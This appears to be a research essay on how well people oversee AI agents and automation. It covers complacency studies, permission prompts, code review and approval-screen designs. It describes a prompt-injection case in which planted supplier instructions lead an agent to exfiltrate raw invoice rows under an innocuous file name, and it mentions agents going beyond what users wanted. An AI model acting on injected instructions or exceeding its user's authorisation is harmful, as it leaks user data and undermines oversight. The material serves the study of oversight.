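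*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people operated a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first in more detail. In that experiment, 24 participants each did three jobs at once: keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks, and supervising an automatic system that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

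In every ten-minute block, 16 faults occurred at unpredictable moments, and each fault moved a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. Usually the automatic system detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

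For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of these participants, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The two groups did about equally well in the first block. In each of the next eleven, participants with changing automation were significantly better at catching the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught over 80% of them. Detection stayed low in the group with constant reliability. When the researchers shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, this group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

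Whether the constant automation caught 14 faults or only nine made no significant difference. The less reliable system missed seven faults in ten minutes, too many to count as "usually right", but the people supervising it did no better. With only about six people at each level, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it suggests that steady performance dulls attention at least as much as reliability does. The researchers had expected something like this because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising it if nothing changes.

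When watching the gauges was their only job, participants caught the faults the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This fits the view that competing tasks cause complacency, and it makes it harder to explain complacency with Anders. The aircraft was simulated, so no lives were at stake whether participants had one task or several. If people can watch gauges well when nothing is at stake, a failure to feel the stakes cannot be the whole reason they watch badly when they are busy.

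### Correcting an AI's figures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a much larger experiment as evidence that automation bias persists with AI. According to the report, people were less likely to correct suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The original results are more mixed than this summary suggests.

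Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen all the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

Half of the workers also had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The extra effort made them object less often, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who only had to click. The two kinds of mistake matter about equally in emissions tables, but when someone oversees an AI agent, approving a destructive command usually does far more harm than refusing a harmless one.

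Beck and colleagues also tested whether first impressions matter. Some workers saw three correct figures at the start and others saw three wrong ones, but the two groups judged the remaining seven equally well. Three examples may be too few to produce complacency, which took about 20 minutes to appear in the cockpit simulation.

Offering the most accurate tenth of workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, did not raise accuracy either. This is some evidence that the limit persists despite incentives, though most workers had little chance of winning the bonus. Beck and colleagues suspect that people were already trying hard and that some of the errors were simply too difficult. Workers caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for what counted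 as a valid answer, and trying harder does not help much with these if a worker hasn't understood the rule.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or sex did. Workers sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. AI companies presumably employ few people who dislike AI, so they may be short of the people best suited to checking it.

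Some experiments have found the opposite problem, that people trust an AI's advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received an AI's advice and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to switch to a wrong recommendation. But these participants had worked out their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a programmer who receives a permission prompt has usually formed no opinion of the command.

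Expertise may also protect people from automation bias more than the older research suggested. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Some of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, but found much weaker evidence of bias. Many of the others used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found automation bias in experts too, but experts could still be less prone to it than other people. Thirteen studies are too few to establish the size of any difference.

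### One dangerous command in a long session

In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the company's automated check, and they did worse as their sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout.

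The decline could reflect complacency, or it could reflect differences between the testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages describe different people, and those who had got through 50 prompts may have included more who had clicked quickly from the start. Repetition also cannot explain most of the failure, because testers let about 83% of the dangerous commands through even early on, before they had had much time to get bored.

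The mock environment probably explains some of this. Testers also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and some may have guessed correctly that approving a command would never run anything dangerous.

These testers would have added little to the automated check, because they stopped only six commands that it let through. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the automated check alone.

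Outside the experiment, users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. If 97% of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of them. Users may also reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, and doing so at the start saves them a good deal of work.

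Users' settings are more revealing. About a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A company that relies on user approval as a safeguard should first find out how many users are still asked to approve commands.

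Anthropic had a commercial interest in a good result for the check, which lets agents run longer without interruption. Business customers who adopted it produced about 25% more code changes. An earlier Anthropic post reported a less favourable result, with the check missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check often detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

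Both posts also recommend that people review high-stakes actions themselves. This is sensible, since the experiment tested ordinary clicking, not careful review. But it leaves people to make the rarest and most serious decisions after they have stopped practising on the easy ones. Bainbridge described much the same situation in automated plants.

### Checking without finding the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who, unlike most of those testers, looked at what the agent had done. They had 36 participants complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the automatic tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not cover. Participants knew that the tests checked only basic functions.

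Participants readily dealt with the visible defects, which is unsurprising because they could not hand in a program until it passed the tests. Silent defects were much harder. Participants fixed 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first round of tasks. After seeing how their first three programs had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed a defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their first-round results did not significantly change this. The time they took was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. If the same is true elsewhere, a company would learn more from timing its reviewers than from asking how confident they are.

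Most of the people who missed a defect had checked something. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required tests. But in 23 cases these checks were generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 cases participants investigated a risk relevant to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more by other routes. In five of the 35 cases, participants had the evidence but did not realise what it meant.

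One task was to write a program that kept a running total of a customer's charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. To think of the refund test, a participant had to suspect that the program might mishandle refunds, so even a conscientious overseer can miss an error because she didn't foresee it.

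Programming knowledge seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed work to AI agents were not detectably better at noticing when an agent had gone wrong.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one. When one correct program came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, the result resembles that of the cockpit simulation, where participants stayed alert while the automation's reliability kept changing. It also suggests that the planted errors Mitchell and colleagues recommend would have to be fairly frequent to keep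 reviewers alert.

In interviews, participants said they checked more when they thought more was at stake. One said the tasks had felt unimportant and added, "For a high-stakes task, I would check more." This is the best support here for the idea that people look carefully only when something seems to matter. But the evidence is self-reported, and the same participants were confident about programs that did not work.

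### Twice the code and no more reversals

Reduced checking may do little harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go into the product. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month per active developer, and AI was writing about 90% of them.

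The number of people reviewing this work grew much more slowly, and they did less with each change:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If human review had been preventing many serious mistakes, developers should soon have started undoing more of their changes. Instead, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

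This is good evidence that quality does not collapse as soon as people check less. The automated reviews may have made up for the missing human ones, or the human reviews may never have caught very much. Reviewers may also have chosen well where to spend their time. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval.

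He and colleagues do not claim more than this. Reversals are a crude measure that misses defects nobody has found yet, accidents after release, and code that will be hard to maintain. A steady share can also hide a growing total. The company was producing about three times as many pull requests overall, and He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4. Counting reversals also treats a misplaced button and a leaked customer database as one mistake each, so a company's error rate could fall for years while the worst error it was likely to make became steadily more serious.

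Code review has become less detailed too. Bodkin and colleagues found that human reviewers now write about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as they did in early 2024. The decline includes changes with no traceable use of AI. About 80% of those changes still receive a formal review, the same as before, so a company that counted only completed reviews would have missed the decline.

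### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody should check everything, since an overseer who reads each command with complete care will get little else done. Checking a request is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* × *c* > *k*

Here *p* is the probability that the request is harmful, *H* is the size of the harm, *c* is the chance that the check will catch a harmful request, and *k* is the cost of checking.

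Suppose a hospital's AI agent makes one harmful request in 100,000. Reading each request properly takes a minute, which costs the hospital a dollar, and catches half of the harmful ones. A harmful request corrupts patients' prescriptions, and fixing them costs $1,000 per patient.

If each harmful request affects 50 patients, it does $50,000 of harm, and checking a request is worth 25 cents on average. Reading 100,000 requests would cost $100,000 and save an average of $25,000, so the hospital is better off if the overseer doesn't read them. Skipping them is a sensible use of her time, though it may look like complacency to an outsider.

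If each harmful request affects 50,000 patients, the harm is $50 million and the same one-minute check is worth $250. She should then read every request, even if each one takes an hour.

But suppose she weighs harms as people did in the flood experiment, where concern grew with the number of lives to the power of 0.19. She will treat harm to 50,000 patients as only about eight times as bad as harm to one:

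| | 50 patients | 50,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | $50,000 | $50 million |
| What a check is worth | $0.25 | $250 |
| Harm as she weighs it | $2,100 | $7,800 |
| What a check seems worth to her | $0.01 | $0.04 |
| Cost of a check | $1 | $1 |

She will skip the check whether a request could affect 50 patients or 50,000. This does no harm with 50, since the check was not worth making, but it is a serious mistake with 50,000. Nobody could tell from her approval rate alone whether she was being efficient or numb. The figures are only illustrative, and with milder numbing (any exponent above about 0.49) she would still have read the requests that could affect 50,000 people.

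This calculation connects complacency with Anders's thesis. From a long run of harmless requests, an overseer learns that *p* is small but nothing about *H*. If she also gives a large harm too little weight, her calculation gives her no reason to keep reading. Complacency can start without numbing, as the cockpit experiments showed, but numbing can sustain it in the cases where she ought to overcome it.

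She may also be too quick to conclude that *p* is small. An agent that makes a harmful request once in every 67 still has about a 5% chance of making 200 harmless requests in a row, which can make it seem thoroughly trustworthy. At that error rate, checking would be worth more than $370 a request even with only 50 patients at risk. She would need to see about 300,000 harmless requests in a row to rule out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence. No individual will see that many, but a developer with millions of users can, and it could tell her what it finds.

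The problem gets worse if *p* and *H* change at the same time. Suppose the next version of the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes but handles jobs ten times as large. The expected harm and the value of checking stay the same. The overseer sees the agent's work every day, so she will notice that it makes fewer mistakes, but she may have no experience of the larger ones until one happens. She will probably check less, and the developer can truthfully tell her that the new version is more reliable.

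The quality of the check also matters. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. A glance that catches about 5% of what remains does little good, and it still interrupts the reviewer. Reading more carefully raises both *c* and *k*, so it is a better use of her time only if she does it rarely and where the possible harm is large.

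Besides being indifferent to large numbers, an overseer might underestimate *H* because the patients suffer the harm, while the check takes up her own time. If she considers only her own interests, she will check too little however vividly she imagines the patients. An employer could correct this by giving her paid time to read requests and holding her responsible for the ones she approves. These measures would help less if she was trying to do right by the patients but felt almost the same about 50 of them as about 50,000.

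The experiments with gauges, emissions tables and planted commands cannot distinguish between these explanations, because none of them varied the number of people at risk. Researchers could easily do so. They could give overseers the same requests with the same error rate, tell some that a mistake would affect 50 patients and others that it would affect 50,000, and measure how long each group spent reading. They would have to state the number before the overseers decided whether to read. In ordinary use, an overseer often has to study a request to find out how many people it could affect, and by then she has already spent the time a check takes.

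## Does showing people the consequences improve their decisions?

An approval screen could save the overseer some of that time by stating what a request would do before she decides whether to study it. With this remedy, the designers aim to give her the right facts. Anders wanted people to stretch their imaginations until they could picture the effects and feel them, which a list of facts may not achieve.

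### Four ways to ask about an invoice

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless by themselves but complete something the user has forbidden. In the main example, a user asks an AI agent to reconcile some suppliers' invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, she has to connect the file with the earlier copying and with her instruction to send only totals.

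The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, who each used one of four approval screens:

- A plain prompt briefly described the action.
- A second screen added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- A third also quoted the user's original instruction and listed what the agent had done so far, in order.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but assembled them into a statement of the consequences. It said, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and that the agent would send it to the auditor. Volunteers could open the steps that supported this, and had to decide for themselves whether it broke the instruction.

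Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which made 960 decisions in all.

| | Plain prompt | Exact details | Full log | Statement of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 8.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Assembling them into a statement may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, volunteers with the statement approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. Decisions took about five seconds less with the statement than with the log, but twice as long as with the plain prompt. Volunteers also found the statement considerably more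 demanding than the plain prompt.

Refusals of legitimate requests matter more than the table suggests, because in ordinary use nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people make mistakes at the same rates as in the study. Out of 100,000 requests, people shown the statement instead of the plain prompt would stop about 31 more unsafe ones and refuse about 5,800 more legitimate ones, or nearly 190 for each additional unsafe request stopped. That might be worth accepting to protect hospital records but not a programmer's test files. The ratio is rough because the difference in refusals rests on only seven decisions. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably also read less carefully than these volunteers.

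When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the statement did not help. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed to explain a consequence that passes through several files. The sample is small, but overseers most need help with these cases.

The statement also depends on a monitoring program that records the agent's actions and traces which files came from which. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions itself, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. As in Anthropic's experiment, an automated check seems to have done better than people, although the people and the monitor worked on different cases.

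If the monitor misses a violation, the overseer will see a reassuring statement or none. In the hospital example, the monitor could warn the overseer about the prescriptions only if it had a record of the pharmacy's software using the old files. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested whether people would notice such errors.

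### Photographs and donations

Hossain and colleagues did not vary how many people a mistake would harm, so their study provides little evidence about how people weigh the size of a harm. Anders thought people would weigh it better if they could picture the victims more clearly. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016) examined whether clearer pictures lead people to give more in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*. They asked 168 people in Germany how much they would donate to one or five starving children, and showed half of the participants the children's names and photographs. Those participants reported a more coherent mental image of the children, averaging 3.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the others. People with clearer images tended to feel more sympathy, and those who felt more sympathy tended to offer more.

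The results were weaker with real money. Another 168 people in Oregon could donate part of the $14 they had just earned. Seeing a child's name and photograph again produced clearer mental images, and people with clearer images again felt more sympathy. But Dickert and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the photograph on donations through clearer images and sympathy. People who saw the photograph gave about $2.74 on average, compared with $2.94 for those who did not. The links between images, sympathy and giving are also only correlations, so sympathy might produce the clearer images.

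Clearer images did not make people in either experiment more responsive to the number of children. In the German experiment, the photographs may even have made them less responsive. People who saw photographs offered an average of €64 for one child and €35 for five, while those who did not offered €33 for one and €51 for five. Each group had only about 42 people and their offers varied widely, so this reversal may be partly due to chance.

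It does fit an earlier finding, however. In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich compared valuing something by feeling with valuing it by calculation. People who relied on feeling responded to whether there was anything to save, but hardly to how much. Those who calculated came closer to responding in proportion to the amount. *Frozen by stress* describes one of the experiments, in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotionally rich way would donate about as much to save one panda as to save four.

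This is a serious problem for Anders's remedy, because an overseer who learned to feel more might care more about everyone and still hardly distinguish 50 patients from 50,000. Anders could fairly reply that glancing at a photograph is nothing like the strenuous exercise he had in mind. None of these experiments trained anyone's imagination for weeks or months, so his full remedy remains untested.

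### Judging two harms side by side

Comparison does more than imagery to make people respond to numbers. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw only one appeal would give no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100. When people saw both appeals, they would give almost twice as much for 200.

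Erlandsson's own ten experiments had 9,187 participants. In one, some people rated a project to treat one identified child with cancer, and others rated a project to treat three unidentified children. Both projects scored about 80 out of 100. When people saw the projects side by side, the single child's project scored 63 and the other scored 87, and only 13% of people who had to choose picked the single child. *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021) reports a similar pattern in donations. In its three experiments with 1,348 people, those who saw several appeals gave more to larger groups, the largest of which had 12 members.

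Seeing options together seems to work by making people calculate. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that people take longer over such comparisons and rely more on quantities and less on feeling. Comparison therefore helps people weigh options without expanding their imagination, so Anders might not have considered it a remedy.

Showing people the consequences does not remove every distortion. Erlandsson also tested the mistake made by an engineer who takes pride in preventing 90% of a small harm, which is judging by the proportion helped rather than the number. People who saw one project at a time gave a score of 73 to treating four patients out of four, but only 44 to treating six out of 100. When the projects were shown side by side, the scores were 80 and 63. When people had to choose, 46% still picked the project that treated fewer patients.

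Comparing options can also introduce a bias. Erlandsson found that people who saw one project at a time rated treating four patients now about the same as treating six a year later. When people saw both projects, they rated the immediate one higher, and 80% of those who had to choose picked it. Some preference for the present is reasonable, since a lot can change in a year. But an evaluator who compared releasing a model now with delaying it might give too little weight to the people the delay would protect later. Hsee and Zhang (2004) add in *Distinction Bias* that comparing options can lead people to mispredict how they will feel about an outcome, because they will usually experience it without seeing the alternative.

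A related method starts with one person, like the debater who asked whether the judge would make one person ill to save a thousand dollars. In *Unit Asking*, Hsee and colleagues reported that people donated more to a group if they first said how much they would give to one member, and thought this was because donors scaled up their first answer consistently. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) tested this in four donation studies with 2,045 people and found only a one-off increase, with people offering no more for larger groups than for smaller ones. In a fifth study, which asked people to value a benefit instead of making a donation, the number did affect their answers, but it did so however they were asked. Thinking about one person first is apparently not enough, and an overseer may need someone to do the multiplication for her.

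### *The Day After*

In November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear war and its aftermath. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million. The broadcast was an unusually large test of Anders's hope that people would act differently if they could imagine the bomb's effects.

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reports that Americans, without being shown the consequences, mostly pictured nuclear war in the abstract and thought more of ruined buildings than of injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima spoke almost entirely of human misery. The Americans' survey answers implied that they had about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet they seldom worried about it, as Anders would have expected.

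Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film. After watching it, people were much more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival, and they thought about nuclear war more often for several weeks. But the studies repeatedly found no change in their opinions about arms control or defence spending. This is weaker evidence against Anders than it seems, because the film did not recommend a policy and 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons. Crossen and colleagues surveyed people before and after the film on the night of the broadcast and found one surprising change, a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Reagan.

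Anders wanted fear to make people act rather than hide, and *The Day After* seems to have done a little of both. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. People had become less confident that they could help prevent a war and less eager to survive one, but more of them intended to take action against nuclear weapons. Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, so the publicity must have had some effect. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of media coverage and greater public involvement in the debate over nuclear arms.

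Fiske's explanation is that thinking about an issue more often strengthens whatever people were already inclined to do. Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and had concrete images of screaming people and burning buildings, which is close to what Anders asked of everyone. But they also believed that citizens could prevent a war. Survivalists thought about nuclear war a lot too, but they believed that it couldn't be prevented and that they could live through it, so they stored food and built shelters.

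The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who could change policy. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) counts his viewing of it among the events that led him to reverse his rhetoric and policy on nuclear weapons. However, that same autumn a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming missiles, and the Soviet Union put its forces on a war footing during a NATO exercise. Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before he saw the film. Nobody can say how much the film added, though an effect on someone who already agreed with its message would fit Fiske's explanation.

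### Roger Fisher's proposal

Two years before the film, the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher suggested a much more drastic way to make a president face the consequences. Fisher had been a pilot in the Second World War and took part in the Camp David peace negotiations, as Galchen (2025) recounts in *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?* He proposed placing the nuclear launch codes inside the chest of a young volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife and accompany the president everywhere. To launch the weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer personally.

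Fisher was worried about a president's distance from the deaths he would order. In a passage reprinted by Boing Boing (2015), he imagines a president at a staff meeting who treats nuclear war as an abstract question and announces, "On SIOP Plan One, the decision is affirmative." Under his proposal, the president would have to look at someone and understand what an innocent death is.

Fisher put the idea to friends in the Pentagon. According to the text reproduced in siawyoung's blog post *Roger Fisher on proxy murder*, they were horrified and told him, "Having to kill someone would distort the President's judgment." They feared that he might never push the button. Fisher reported their answer because it supported his point that a president's judgement is already distorted if one death would stop him when tens of millions would not. His friends also seem to have assumed, as Anders claimed,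 that killing one person by hand is harder than killing a multitude with a button.

Still, their objection to Fisher's proposal was reasonable, because one more death adds almost nothing to a toll of tens of millions and so should not change a sound decision. A vivid death can easily get too much weight, as the named engineer's did in the leaking-train experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues. The proposal might also weaken deterrence, because an enemy could doubt that the president would ever retaliate.

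A defender of the proposal can answer that a strong bias towards refusing is worth having because a mistaken launch is so much worse than a mistaken refusal. This is persuasive for nuclear war, but such a bias has little to do with weighing consequences. The president would have to kill one volunteer whether he wanted to destroy a single base or every city in the Soviet Union, so the ordeal would make him more reluctant to do either without helping him distinguish between them. It might even make that harder, since *Frozen by stress* reports that stress makes people less sensitive to scope.

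An AI company could use a milder version by requiring an evaluator to meet someone a new model might harm before she approves its release. This would be useful if nearly every release were a mistake. But if many releases do more good than harm, the meeting might make her as reluctant to approve a valuable medical model as a dangerous one.

### Who gets into the picture

She would also have to meet a particular victim, and some victims are much easier to find than others. In a comparison that Small (2010) cites, private donations averaged $1,839 for each person affected by Hurricane Katrina and $10 for each person affected by AIDS. The 2005 Kashmir earthquake attracted $37 per victim, and malaria $3 per patient. Donors may have had other reasons, including how close they felt to the victims. But Västfjäll and colleagues point out that sudden disasters come with dramatic pictures and personal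 stories, while chronic disease and hunger are mostly invisible.

An AI company could easily show an evaluator a user whom a chatbot had misled. It could not show her the victims of a future attack, or a patient who would die next year because the company had delayed a useful model. Whoever picked the example could therefore tilt her decision either way. Picking cases at random from everyone affected would help, but the sample could include only people the company could already identify.

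Presenting a large group as a single unit is another way to represent more people than a photograph can show. *More for the many* found that people donated more for endangered animals that appeared to move in unison and for children who formed a family. But it also found that people judge a group more extremely when it seems unified, so the method might backfire for victims whom the decision-maker already dislikes, such as the citizens of an enemy country.

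### From a dozen victims to two million

A statement of consequences helps an overseer mainly with foreseeing, because it supplies a connection she might have missed. Reading it is also a quicker way to check than reading a full log, but she still has to choose to read it. Vivid images can hold people's attention for a few weeks, so they might bring a bored overseer back to checking, though none of these studies tested that. The images did not make people better at weighing. Comparison clearly improves weighing, at least when somebody has already worked out the numbers.

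Most of the evidence for comparison, however, involves very small numbers, such as three patients, 12 people in need or 200 polar bears. The main exception is the survey in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. Comparison there led most supporters of the strike that would kill two million people to oppose it, but the choice was hypothetical and the researchers supplied the death tolls. None of these studies tested a remedy on a real decision with millions of lives at stake.

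An AI company could test, at little risk, whether comparing releases improves its evaluators' judgment. It could ask them to judge past releases whose effects it already knows, some one at a time and others side by side, and see which method led them to rate the most harmful releases as the worst.
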